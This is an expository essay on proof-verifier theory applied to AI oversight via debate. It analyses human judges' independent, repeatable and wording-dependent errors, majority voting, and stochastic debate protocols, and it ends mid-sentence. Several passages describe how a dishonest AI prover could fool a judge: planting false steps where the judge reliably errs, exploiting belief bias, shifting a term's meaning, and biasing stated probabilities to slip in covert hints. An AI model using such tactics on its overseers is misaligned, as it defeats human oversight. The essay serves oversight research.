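# Fallible and Persuadable Human Judges in the Role of a Proof Verifier

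## What a proof verifier guarantees and how a human judge differs

In computational complexity theory, a proof system is a procedure by which a weak party, the verifier, checks a claim made by a much stronger party, the prover. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier has little computing time and does not assume that anything the prover says is true. Since the 1980s, theorists have found that such a verifier can check far more than it could compute alone, and that a prover can almost never convince it of a false claim.

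Researchers in AI oversight have borrowed the prover-verifier arrangement because they face a similar problem. Someone has to decide whether to accept an AI system's output, such as a legal contract, a long mathematical proof or a research plan, when checking it line by line is impractical. The AI acts as the prover, and a human judge does some or all of the verifier's work. But the theorems assume that the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check correctly, whereas people misread, tire, cling to first impressions and sometimes accept a bad argument because it sounds good. Whether the guarantees carry over to a human judge depends on exactly what they are and on what kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

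### Certificates and deterministic checks

In the simplest proof system, a prover sends one written argument and a verifier checks it mechanically. One example uses graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover who claims that two graphs are isomorphic sends a relabelling. The verifier applies it, compares the lines and accepts if they match.

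Problems of this sort make up the class NP. Write $L$ for the set of true statements of some type. $L$ is in NP if there is a deterministic verifier $V$, running in time polynomial in the length of the statement $x$, such that

$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a certificate } w \text{ of polynomial length with } V(x,w)=1.$$

Every true statement has a certificate that $V$ accepts, and no false statement has one. The false-accept rate is therefore zero, whether $w$ comes from an honest mathematician or a swindler.

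Goldreich (2007) points out in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* that distrust of the prover underlies every proof system, while the verifier is trusted in one respect, to follow its predetermined procedure. That trust is harder to justify when the verifier is a human judge.

The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* shows that a deterministic verifier gains nothing by asking questions. The prover can predict every question, so it can write out the whole conversation in advance, and the transcript serves as an ordinary certificate.

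### Soundness against every prover

In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced proof systems in which the verifier may both ask questions and toss coins. The standard example is proving that two graphs are not isomorphic, the opposite of the claim above. Nobody knows a short certificate for this in general, since ruling out one relabelling doesn't rule out the others. An interactive proof of it takes three steps.

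1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs by a coin toss, shuffles its labels at random and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
2. The prover names the graph from which the shuffled copy came.
3. The verifier accepts if the answer matches the coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with unlimited computing power always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of the first looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the second, so the message holds no information about the coin and any prover is right with probability one half. A prover that falsely claims they are not isomorphic passes twenty rounds with probability $2^{-20}$, less than one in a million.

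The general definition has two halves. Let $r$ stand for the verifier's coin tosses. An interactive proof for $L$ satisfies

- completeness: if $x \in L$, there is a prover $P$ with $\Pr_r[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after talking to } P] \ge 2/3$;
- soundness: if $x \notin L$, then for every prover $P^*$, $\Pr_r[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after talking to } P^*] \le 1/3$.

The constants are a convention, because repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict (amplification) pushes both errors towards zero.

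The soundness condition covers every prover $P^*$ and every false claim, rather than averaging over typical ones. A cheating prover may know the verifier's entire program and may have prepared for years, but it does not know the outcome of the verifier's coin tosses. The probability of error is taken over those tosses alone. When the graph verifier accepts a false claim, it has shuffled and compared correctly but been unlucky, with a probability that anyone could have calculated beforehand. Furer, Goldreich and colleagues (1989) remark in *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* that the error bounds assume ideal, unbiased coins and may fail if the verifier uses pseudorandom numbers instead.

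Tolerating some chance of error lets the verifier check a very wide range of claims. The 1990 theorem IP = PSPACE shows that the claims with interactive proofs are exactly those a computer can decide using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. These include claims about which player wins a board game of bounded length under perfect play.

### Why some error has to stay

Furer and colleagues studied whether a better design could remove the error altogether, and their answers for the two guarantees differ sharply.

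Requiring perfect completeness, where the honest prover never fails on a true claim, does not reduce the set of claims that interactive proofs can prove. The construction starts with a protocol in which the verifier tosses $k$ coins in all and errs with probability $\varepsilon$ below $1/(3k)$. The prover first sends $k$ strings $s_1,\dots,s_k$ of $k$ bits each. The parties then run $k$ copies of the protocol in parallel. The verifier tosses coins for a single string $r$ and uses $r \oplus s_i$ (each bit of $r$ flipped wherever $s_i$ has a 1) as its coins in copy $i$. It accepts if any copy accepts.

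For a true claim, the chance that randomly chosen strings leave some $r$ losing in every copy is at most $2^k\varepsilon^k$, which is below $2^{-k}$. So some choice of strings leaves no such $r$, and a prover of unlimited power can find it. A cheating prover wins any single copy with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so it wins at least one with probability at most $k\varepsilon$, which is still under one third. The repair takes one extra round.

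If a verifier has perfect soundness, meaning it never accepts a false claim whatever its coin tosses, then a single accepting conversation, written down with those coin tosses, proves the claim. An NP verifier can replay this transcript and confirm that each message was legitimate. A claim has such a transcript exactly when it is true, so everything a perfectly sound verifier can check is already in NP. Goldreich concludes that the power of interactive proofs comes from tolerating soundness error, and that randomness without such error would not be enough.

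No one has proved how much a verifier gives up by requiring perfect soundness. Almost everyone in the field thinks that NP is much smaller than PSPACE, but there is no proof. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses AI-generated proofs from November 2026, but these settle only an algebraic analogue of the related P versus NP question.

This result means that accepting a false claim occasionally does not by itself disqualify a human judge, since even the best verifiers in the theory do so. Human judges and these verifiers differ in where their errors come from and whether the prover can influence those errors.

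### A person in the verifier's place

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, explicitly replaced the proof verifier with a human judge $H$. They modelled $H$ as an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm that labels a statement true or false, and asked which questions it could help settle. A judge who answers questions directly, $H(q)$, handles P, the class of efficiently solvable problems. A judge who checks an answer $x$ found by an AI handles NP, where the question is whether there is an $x$ with $H(q,x)=1$. If a second AI then looks for a flaw $y$ in the answer, the question becomes whether there is an $x$ such that $H(q,x,y)=1$ for all $y$, which is a step beyond NP. In debate, two provers argue opposite sides before the judge in this way, and with a polynomial number of alternating moves the procedure reaches all of PSPACE.

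Their example of counting prime numbers shows how little the judge has to do. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks a side, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

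*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate with a deterministic verifier and requires that the honest prover can always force the right verdict. Because debate has a second prover, this is consistent with the result of Furer and colleagues that a verifier that never errs can verify only claims in NP. A transcript that ends in Alice's favour does not prove her claim, since Bob may have played badly. Debate therefore avoids the error that coin tosses introduce, but its guarantee holds only if whoever defends the truth plays well. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) counts this among the assumptions that may not be realistic, because it requires the two AIs to have equal abilities and one of them to be truthful.

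In one protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a logical circuit, Bob points to one gate that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate. The judge reads about $\log_2 S + 3$ bits for a circuit of $S$ gates, or roughly 23 bits for a million gates. This takes very little human time, but the verdict on the whole computation depends on that one check, and nothing later in the protocol corrects a mistake in it.

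Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only" and rested their proposal on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They read the PSPACE argument as implying a threshold of judging ability above which the AI's capacity is the only practical limit on debate. They left open whether humans are above that threshold.

### The judge as a black box

Unlike an algorithm $H$, a person has no code that a prover can reason about or a mathematician can analyse. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a function $\mathcal{O}$ that takes a question of fixed length and returns yes or no without showing how it reached the answer. They model the AI's task as a computation $M^{\mathcal{O}}$ that can query $\mathcal{O}$ as it runs. The oracle is deterministic in the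 simpler version of the model and stochastic in the other, where each reply is a fresh random draw, so the same question can get different answers when asked again.

Their worked example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell the AI to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws and run a statistical analysis on the rest. The oracle $\mathcal{O}$ answers questions such as whether a study has a clear flaw. During training, the AI provers predict what a person would answer, and the verifier consults human raters only about the step in dispute. Completeness and soundness are defined as before, except that every party now has access to $\mathcal{O}$. This access matters because IP = PSPACE fails once a computation may consult an arbitrary oracle, whereas the PSPACE result for debate still holds.

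The oracle and the verifier can be different people, even from different organisations. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, describe an AI that drafts a fitness-for-duty assessment from an employee's medical records. The AI is the prover. The verifier is the employer, who wants to know whether the employee is fit to work at heights and decides whether to accept the AI's conclusion. That conclusion depends on how a physician judges the records, so the physician is the oracle, and the physician's judgement is part of the computation under review.

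### A judge who defines the answer and a judge who checks it

Much of the literature moves between two jobs that a human judge can have, and the guarantees mean different things in each.

In the first, the judge's answers are the standard of correctness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write of contracts that "correctness is defined by human judgement". In their caffeine example, prover A leaves out a study and states a 75% probability that a rater would find it flawed. If prover B objects, the verifier polls human raters, and A wins if close to 75% of them find the study flawed, whether or not it actually is. An honest prover in this protocol is one that accurately predicts the raters' judgements, including their mistaken ones.

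The second job is to check something that is true or false regardless of what the judge thinks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models this job with a fixed ground-truth map $v$, which assigns "true" or "false" to every statement under discussion. Neither the AI nor the person can consult $v$. The person is the verifier and may carry out a check wrongly. Soundness bounds the chance that the person accepts a statement that $v$ marks as false. The paper contrasts this model with earlier formal analyses of debate and of single-prover protocols, which treat human judgements as defining what is correct and use an efficient algorithm as the verifier.

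An experienced teacher can review a proof for both clarity and correctness. The teacher's opinion more or less settles whether the proof is clear enough for second-year students, but the teacher can be wrong about whether line 40 follows from line 39.

So a theorem that is sound relative to $\mathcal{O}$ guarantees agreement with the judge, but showing agreement with the world requires a further argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained AI is safe to deploy, makes separate claims that the model standing in for the human judge has bounded systematic error with respect to the human, and that the human has bounded systematic error "with respect to reality". No proof-system theorem establishes the second claim. The sketch proposes to support it with trial debates, which developers can use to score judges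 against known answers in mathematics, but only to check for known biases where nobody knows the answers.

A single paper can also blur the two jobs. Chen and colleagues say that human judgement dictates whether a contract is correct, then defend one of their assumptions by saying that human judgement is "already error-prone". If the judge's answers defined correctness, they could not contain errors. They most likely mean that the real standard is what careful people would say on reflection, and that any single answer is a noisy or biased measurement of it. That position is sensible, but it brings back a standard outside the judge, so we must again ask how the judge's answers depart from it.

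### Three kinds of mistake

Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem, and the two narrow their dispute until one small inference is left for the judge. We can define the errors using a simpler version of this case, in which a proof has 10,000 steps, exactly one of them false, and a reviewer judges each step they are shown.

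Suppose first that the reviewer knows the mathematics but has lapses of attention, so that each reading has an independent 10% chance of missing the false step. This independent error resembles the verifier's coin flips in that the prover cannot predict it and repetition helps. The false step survives two readings with probability 1% and three with probability 0.1%. The stochastic oracle of Brown-Cohen and colleagues describes a judge of this type. Independent error can also lead the reviewer to reject a correct proof. If the reviewer wrongly objects to one correct step in a thousand, and one objection is enough to reject, a flawless proof of 10,000 steps passes a single reading about once in 22,000 attempts.

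Now suppose that the reviewer is perfectly attentive but believes that a limit of continuous functions is always continuous. (The functions $x^n$ on the interval from 0 to 1 are a counterexample, since their limit jumps at 1.) If the false step relies on this belief, the reviewer passes it on every reading. This is repeatable error, meaning that the reviewer gets a fixed set $B$ of questions wrong every time. Rereading does not correct these errors, and a second reviewer helps only if they do not share the belief. Repeatable error matters even when $B$ is tiny. A reviewer who errs on one kind of step in a thousand can score very well on a test with randomly planted mistakes, but a prover who knows $B$ can put the false step there and succeed with certainty. Soundness must hold against every prover, including this one. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as an open problem the case of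 an oracle that answers wrongly on some subset of questions.

In the third case, the false step stays the same but its presentation changes. The reviewer accepts the step one time in ten when it is stated plainly on its own line, and five times in ten when it follows two pages of fluent, correct algebra and is introduced with "clearly". This is message-dependent error. Let $p(s,m)$ be the probability that the reviewer accepts the false step $s$ in the wording $m$. The prover chooses $m$, so soundness depends on the maximum of $p(s,m)$ over all wordings available to the prover, which may be far higher than the average over ordinary mathematical prose.

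The main difference is that a human judge can be persuaded. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and they expect that skilled debaters would learn to exploit it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats random errors as a minor concern because they should average out over training. It considers systematic errors the serious risk, such as those caused by claims that play on biases or emotions. It also describes how a debater can mislead a judge without appealing to emotion, by using one term in two senses in different parts of an argument. A judge who sees only the last small step cannot notice the change in meaning.

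The oracle model can formally account for message-dependent error. If the wording counts as part of the question, two phrasings of a step are two questions, and a phrasing that always fools the judge is another member of $B$. This is valid, but it makes $B$ much larger and lets the prover influence which of its members the judge sees.

Real reviewers show a mix of all three kinds of error. A reviewer may judge a flawed step inconsistently in one phrasing and accept it every time in another. Showing a reviewer the same page twice can help distinguish a lapse from a fixed misconception, though the second verdict is not independent if the reviewer remembers the first. Repeating this test cannot reveal sensitivity to wording, which shows only when someone rewrites the step without changing its content.

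## Theorems for random mistakes in a judge's answers

A judge's mistakes are easiest to correct when they are independent. Majority voting, which is used to amplify proof systems, also works for human judges. The error rate falls exponentially with the number of answers, as long as each answer is wrong with probability below one half.

### Majority votes over independent answers

Let $p < 1/2$ be the probability of a wrong answer, and suppose the judge answers the same question $n$ times, with $n$ odd. A particular sequence of answers containing $k$ wrong ones has probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. If more than half are wrong, this is at most $(p(1-p))^{n/2}$, because each wrong answer beyond the halfway point replaces a factor of $1-p$ with the smaller factor $p$. Exactly half of the $2^n$ possible sequences have a wrong majority, so

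$$\Pr[\text{majority wrong}] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^n.$$

For a judge who is wrong 20% of the time, the expression in brackets is 0.8, so each extra answer cuts the bound by a fifth. The true error is smaller still. A majority of five is wrong when three, four or five answers are wrong, which has probability

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058.$$

A majority of 25 is wrong about 0.037% of the time, or once in 2,700 questions.

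Voting takes many more answers as $p$ approaches one half. To bring the error under 1%, the bound requires 19 answers from a judge who is wrong 20% of the time and 779 from one who is wrong 45% of the time. When $p$ is above one half, as can happen when most judges share a misconception, voting makes a wrong result more likely. If 60% of people would get a question wrong, a majority vote of 25 people is wrong 85% of the time.

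The derivation also needs independent answers, which one person rereading a page doesn't provide. In the 2024 version of their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a human judgement as the reply of a randomly drawn person, much as AI developers already model the ratings used to train language models. In practice, this means asking $n$ different people, whose vote estimates what most of the population would say.

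### When every check has to be right

A 0.037% error rate per vote matters when a verdict depends on thousands of votes. If 25 people vote on each step of a 10,000-step proof, the group's vote will be wrong on 3.7 steps on average, and the chance that it is right on all 10,000 is about 2.5%.

The probability that at least one of $m$ votes fails is at most $m$ times the probability that a given vote fails. To keep the total below $\delta$, it is therefore enough to collect

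$$n \ge \frac{\ln(m/2\delta)}{\ln\left(1/(2\sqrt{p(1-p)})\right)}$$

answers per step. With $p = 0.2$ and $\delta = 1\%$, this comes to 19 answers for a single step and 59 for each of 10,000 steps. The number per step grows only with the logarithm of the proof's length, but the whole proof now takes 590,000 human answers.

Debate can avoid nearly all of that extra work because the verifier checks only the step that Bob disputes. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for a deterministic oracle, this check takes a single query. If at least 80% of people would answer each question correctly, a majority vote of 25 people can replace that query and will be wrong at most 0.037% of the time. This limit doesn't depend on the proof's length, because people vote only once. Neither prover can push the error rate above it by steering the dispute to a particular step, because it holds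 for every step.

This shortcut needs a clear majority answer to every question. People disagree on many matters of judgement, and the result of a computation may depend on how they split. If three quarters of raters think a study of caffeine has a clear flaw, replacing their split with "yes" changes the task.

### The stochastic debate protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a second protocol for this situation. They call their debates "doubly efficient" because the honest prover and the verifier both need only modest computing time, even when the dishonest prover has unlimited time.

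The task is a computation $M^{\mathcal{O}}$ of $T$ steps that writes one bit per step, sometimes by querying the human-judgement oracle $\mathcal{O}$. The oracle's replies are random, so the final bit is too. Alice claims that $M$ outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this. If Alice's claim is false, the probability is below 1/3. The parties agree on a number $d$, which sets how precise Alice has to be. Each round $t$ produces one bit.

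1. Alice states a probability $\hat p_t$ that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits on which it depends.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole-number part to get $z_t$.
3. The next bit is 1 if $z_t \le \hat p_t$, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or aborts, which amounts to accusing Alice of misstating $\hat p_t$.

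If Bob never aborts, the verifier uses the final bit as the verdict without asking a human. If he aborts, the verifier asks the oracle the disputed question $r$ times and computes the share of 1s. Alice loses if that share differs from $\hat p_t$ by $1/(4d)$ or more, and wins otherwise.

The joint coin toss in the second step stops Alice from stating honest probabilities and then choosing convenient outcomes. The sum of the two numbers is uniformly random if either number is, so one honest party is enough. To keep the numbers independent, the protocol requests them from separate copies of the two AIs that cannot communicate, a technique called cross-examination.

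Bob's right to abort keeps Alice's stated probabilities accurate. In every round, an honest Bob makes his own estimate by simulating the oracle, and aborts if Alice's figure differs from it by at least $1/(2d)$. This threshold is twice the verifier's, so a slightly unlucky sample doesn't make him lose the dispute he starts. A dishonest Bob can abort in any round, but if Alice has estimated well, the verifier's resampling confirms her figure with probability at least 49/50.

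*Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023), a post to a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, gives the protocol in about 25 lines of code. Lean has checked the proof that the protocol is correct. The formal version draws the coin from an outside source, so it doesn't cover the joint toss. According to the code's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* (2023), the formal version counts oracle queries but not other computing time, and it uses a slightly weaker stability condition than the paper, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

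### Why small shifts add up

The stability condition is there because Alice can cheat by amounts too small for the verifier to detect. She can shift every stated probability by slightly less than the detection threshold, always in her favour, over millions of steps. Honest estimates also contain small errors, because a finite sample of raters only approximates the opinion of the whole group. Whether these errors change the result depends on the computation.

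Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each reply has a 0.1% chance of being reversed. If a computation reports the share of people who said yes, these errors change its expected result by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But a single reversal changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even, and a computation that reports this would be wrong 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this example to argue that asking people whether the number is odd or even is hardly meaningful, even with real data for every reply.

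They express the requirement as a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output can change as its inputs change. A computation $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz at $\mathcal{O}$ if, for every other oracle $\mathcal{O}'$,

$$\sup_x \left|\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\right| < K \sup_z \left|\Pr[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\right|.$$

The right-hand side contains the largest change in the answer's probability for any single question $z$. If no answer's probability moves by more than 0.001, the probability of the final output moves by less than $0.001K$. Every computation of $T$ steps satisfies the condition for some $K$ proportional to $T$, but a bound with $K$ that large is too weak to be useful.

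Checking a long proof is unstable in this sense if one objection is enough to reject the proof. Suppose reviewers are certain to approve each of 10,000 correct steps. If each approval probability drops by one in 10,000, the chance that all the steps pass falls from 100% to 37%, so $K$ is at least 6,300. Holding a vote on each step, as above, would fix this, because a small shift in approval probability barely changes the result of a vote when the majority is large.

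Stability also matters in a model where the judge's answers are fixed rather than random. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that counts as true if most published papers in a field support it. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers do, and in truth fewer than half do, she has mislabelled at least a sixth of all papers. Bob can pick one of her supporting papers at random and catch a lie with probability at least $\frac{1/6}{2/3} = 1/4$. If she says that 50 out of 99 support it, a single false label can reverse the result, and Bob may have to check all 50. The paper's protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile. That seems a reasonable rule for human evidence too, because an argument that fails if one paper in 99 is misjudged is weak, whoever judges the papers.

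### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.2 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers any set of claims that a $K$-Lipschitz computation can decide in $T$ steps with oracle questions of length $l$. For every such set, there is a debate protocol with cross-examination in which

- an honest Alice defending a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does;
- a dishonest Alice defending a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest Bob;
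- the honest provers run in time $O(K^2 T \log T)$;
- the verifier runs in time $O(K^2 + l \log T)$ and makes $O(K^2)$ queries to the oracle.

The notation $O(\cdot)$ omits a constant multiplier. If $K$ stays fixed as computations get longer, so does the number of human judgements.

The figure of 2/5 comes from adding up the ways in which a false claim can survive. The computation itself outputs 1 with probability up to 1/3 when the claim is false. If Alice misstates a probability by $3/(4d)$ or more, Bob almost always aborts, and the verifier then sides with her less than one time in 50. Smaller misstatements may get through, but together they only amount to running $M$ with a different oracle, one whose answer probabilities are within $1/d$ of the real ones. The protocol sets $d = \lceil 150K \rceil$, so by the Lipschitz condition this changes the outcome by less than $K/d \le 1/150$. Another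 1/25 and 1/50 allow for unlucky samples, and

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{150} + \tfrac{1}{25} + \tfrac{1}{50} = \tfrac{2}{5}.$$

A single debate with a 40% false-accept rate offers little protection, but repeated debates are independent trials, so taking the majority verdict reduces the error. By the bound from the start of this section, the error is below 1% after 193 debates.

### How many judgements "constant" means

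*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a blog post about this line of work, summarises the result by saying that the number of human queries "can be a constant", independent of the computing cost of the original problem. This is accurate, and a reader could easily take it to mean a handful of queries. The paper sets the number of samples in a dispute at $r = 192d^2 \log 100$. Its proof uses the fact that $2e^{-\log 100} = 1/50$, which shows that the logarithm is natural. For the very stable case $K = 1$,

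$$d = 150, \qquad r = 192 \times 150^2 \times 4.605 \approx 19.9 \text{ million}.$$

One dispute therefore takes about 20 million human judgements. At a minute each, that is 166 years of full-time work, and a judge would probably need more than a minute to look for flaws in a study of caffeine. With $K = 10$, the number of judgements rises to 2 billion.

Most of the sampling is needed to reach the required precision. With $d = 150$, the verifier rejects a stated probability that is off by 1/600. If Alice says that 75% of raters would find a flaw and this is disputed, the verifier accepts her claim only if the sample comes out between 74.83% and 75.17%. Under any protocol design, a poll needs about $d^2$ respondents to resolve differences of size $1/d$.

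The constants are not optimised. The proof uses a loose version of the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one. Replacing it with Hoeffding's inequality, another textbook bound, cuts $r$ by a factor of six, to 3.3 million. Also setting $d = 30K$ cuts it to about 133,000 and raises the false-accept rate only to 43%, which repetition can still reduce. The constants in the Lean version also differ from the published ones, and the paper advises readers to trust the Lean ones if unsure. So 20 million shouldn't be read as an estimate of what a real system would need. But even 133,000 is thousands of times larger than the panel of 25 that is enough when every question has a clear majority answer, because measuring how people divide takes far more samples than finding out which side is larger.

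The number of queries the verifier makes also grows with the square of $K$. Once $K$ reaches about $\sqrt{T}$, the verifier makes roughly as many queries as the computation has steps, so the protocol no longer saves work. With the published constants, if the computation involves fewer than 20 million questions, a single dispute takes more work than having people answer every question once, even at $K = 1$.

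To follow the honest strategy at $K = 1$, Alice must also predict, to within 1/1200, the share of raters who would say yes at each step. She does this by simulating $192d^2\log(100T)$ replies per step. The logarithm includes a factor of $T$ because all $T$ estimates must be accurate at once. The simulations take no human time, but they assume an AI that can simulate its judges very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may attribute too much power to the models, and ask whether an approximately correct simulation could be enough.

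Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even at this precision, Alice can bias every stated probability by up to $1/(16d)$, or 1/2400 when $K = 1$, and change her chance of winning by less than 1.4 percentage points. She can use this slack to signal something outside the question being debated. In their example, a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe reaches the right verdict while Alice's choice of evidence hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The hints are tiny, but they accumulate over a long debate. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to a drift in one direction over the last $W$ rounds, which exposes biases smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{W}$ and gives the verifier more rounds to audit. The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues still holds, since it guarantees only the verdict, not what else the judge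 comes to believe.

### Noise between the prover and the verifier

Older work on errors in proof systems doesn't cover fallible judges, because the errors it studies corrupt messages and leave the verifier's reasoning intact.

In *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990), a verifier consults a trustworthy prover of unlimited power while an adversary blocks or alters their messages. Only a modest share of the prover's replies, say one in ten, needs to arrive unchanged. A majority vote is useless, since the other nine can all give the same false answer. If the verifier asks 100 times, the chance that no true reply gets through is about 1 in 38,000, but the verifier still has to recognise a true reply.

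Feige and colleagues solve this by using a game to decide between conflicting answers. They begin with a simpler setting, in which the verifier consults two provers, one of them a liar, about a board game of bounded length. The verifier asks both who would win from the starting position. If they disagree, the one who named White plays White and the other plays Black. The honest prover has named the winning side and plays it perfectly, so the honest prover wins. With a more elaborate version for unlabelled replies, a verifier can settle every claim in PSPACE. If the adversary sees each true message before choosing a false one, the verifier can settle only claims in PSPACE, even with secret coin tosses.

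They compare the verifier to a judge who hears two lawyers and has little time to study the case. This resembles debate with a human judge, except that their judge recognises every illegal move and always knows who has won at the end. If that judge had a 20% chance of misreading the final position, a lying lawyer who had lost the game would still be declared the winner one time in five.

Bishop and Dodis show in *Interactive Coding for Interactive Proofs* that interactive proofs still capture all of PSPACE when an adversary can corrupt a constant fraction of everything the two parties send. The parties regularly compare short fingerprints of their transcripts and go back a round when the fingerprints differ. Just adding an error-correcting code to each message would tolerate only a fraction of about $1/r$ in a conversation of $r$ rounds, because the adversary could concentrate all its corruption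 on one message.

A cheating prover can exploit going back by looking at the verifier's next challenge, blaming the line for its previous answer and asking to try again. The verifier therefore tosses new coins after every retreat. Bishop and Dodis also first amplify the original proof by running many copies in parallel. If each party may go back at most $U$ times, there are at most $2^{r+4U}$ patterns of retreats. With $r+4U+1$ copies, the cheater's chance of success under any one pattern is at most $2^{-(r+4U+1)}$, so its chance summed over all patterns is at most one half. Further repetition reduces this chance as usual.

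Majority voting needs care here because the adversary can concentrate its errors on a few repetitions. Bishop and Dodis therefore tolerate only a tenth of the original error rate overall. The adversary can then exceed the original rate in at most a tenth of the runs, so the other runs still decide the majority.

Their treatment of soundness shows most clearly why none of this carries over to a judge's own mistakes. Soundness already holds against every possible prover, including a cheating prover helped by a hostile channel, so corrupted messages add nothing to the false-accept rate. This argument doesn't cover a mistake by the verifier, which happens after the message has arrived and can turn a rejection into an acceptance whatever the prover sent. Sending a figure in a table twice would help a judge who misreads it, much as it would help with a noisy channel, but it wouldn't help a judge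 who reads the figure correctly and draws the wrong conclusion from it.

### Wrong answers on a subset of questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that their theorem "partially addresses" the fallibility of human judgement. It handles replies that vary, but it gives no protection against a question that nearly everyone gets wrong, because the verifier's estimate will converge on the wrong answer even if it resamples the question 20 million times.

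The Lipschitz condition doesn't help with repeatable errors either. It limits the effect of small shifts on all questions at once, whereas a repeatable error is a large shift on a few. If people answer a single question with a firm "yes" when the truth is "no", the largest difference between the actual oracle and a correct one is 1. For any $K$ of 1 or more, the condition then requires only that the output probability change by less than $K$, which rules out at most a change of exactly 1.

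The open question about such errors has two versions, and later protocols answer part of it. The first is which computations debate can verify if the oracle may err on an arbitrary subset of questions of limited size, so that the mistakes may fall exactly where they do the most damage. The second is whether debate can cope with arbitrary errors on a randomly selected subset.

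## Theorems for a reviewer who sometimes carries out a check wrongly

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how often a human verifier who sometimes carries out a check wrongly will accept a false claim.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025) already treated the human user as an "Effective Verifier", but its guarantees assumed an idealised reviewer and independent rounds, neither of which the newer theorems require.

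### Spot checks on a conference schedule

An AI proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the dialogue starts, the organiser lists everything the claim requires. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and no two sessions that share a speaker or a room may overlap. In each round the organiser draws one of the $J$ requirements on the list at random, asks the AI to point to the relevant records, and compares them with the originals.

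Suppose Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser draws the requirement that Lee's sessions do not overlap and compares the records correctly, the organiser will find the conflict whatever the AI replies, because the AI cannot change the records.

A schedule with a conflict breaks at least one of the $J$ requirements, so each draw picks a broken one with probability at least $1/J$. A check carried out correctly therefore passes a false claim with probability at most $q = 1 - 1/J$, which Zhang and colleagues call the ideal false-pass bound. With ten requirements, $q = 0.9$.

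The organiser may also misread a time. Let $c$ be a lower bound on the probability that they carry out a check correctly. A false claim fails the round whenever the check would expose it and the organiser executes it properly, which happens with probability at least $c(1-q)$. So the false claim passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

With ten requirements and $c = 0.9$, the bound rises only from 0.90 to 0.91. A random draw already misses a single conflict nine times out of ten, so a few misreadings make little difference. If a correct check always exposes a false claim, $q$ is 0 and the bound is $1-c$, or 0.10, because the formula counts every botched check on a false claim as a pass.

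### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

The organiser keeps a running evidence value $M$, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies $M$ by $1/\bar q$. A failed check sets $M$ to 0 and ends the review with a rejection. The organiser accepts the schedule once $M$ reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the false-accept rate they will tolerate, and rejects it if they run out of rounds first. For $\delta = 5\%$ the threshold is 20, which takes 32 passed checks to reach at $\bar q = 0.91$, compared with 29 for an organiser who never errs.

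Zhang and colleagues prove that if the claim is false, $M$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, whatever strategy the prover uses. The proof treats $M$ as a gambler's wealth, an approach that Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, survey. The gambler starts with one unit and stakes all of it, round after round, on the check passing. A win multiplies the stake by $1/\bar q_m$, where the subscript marks the round. When the claim is false,

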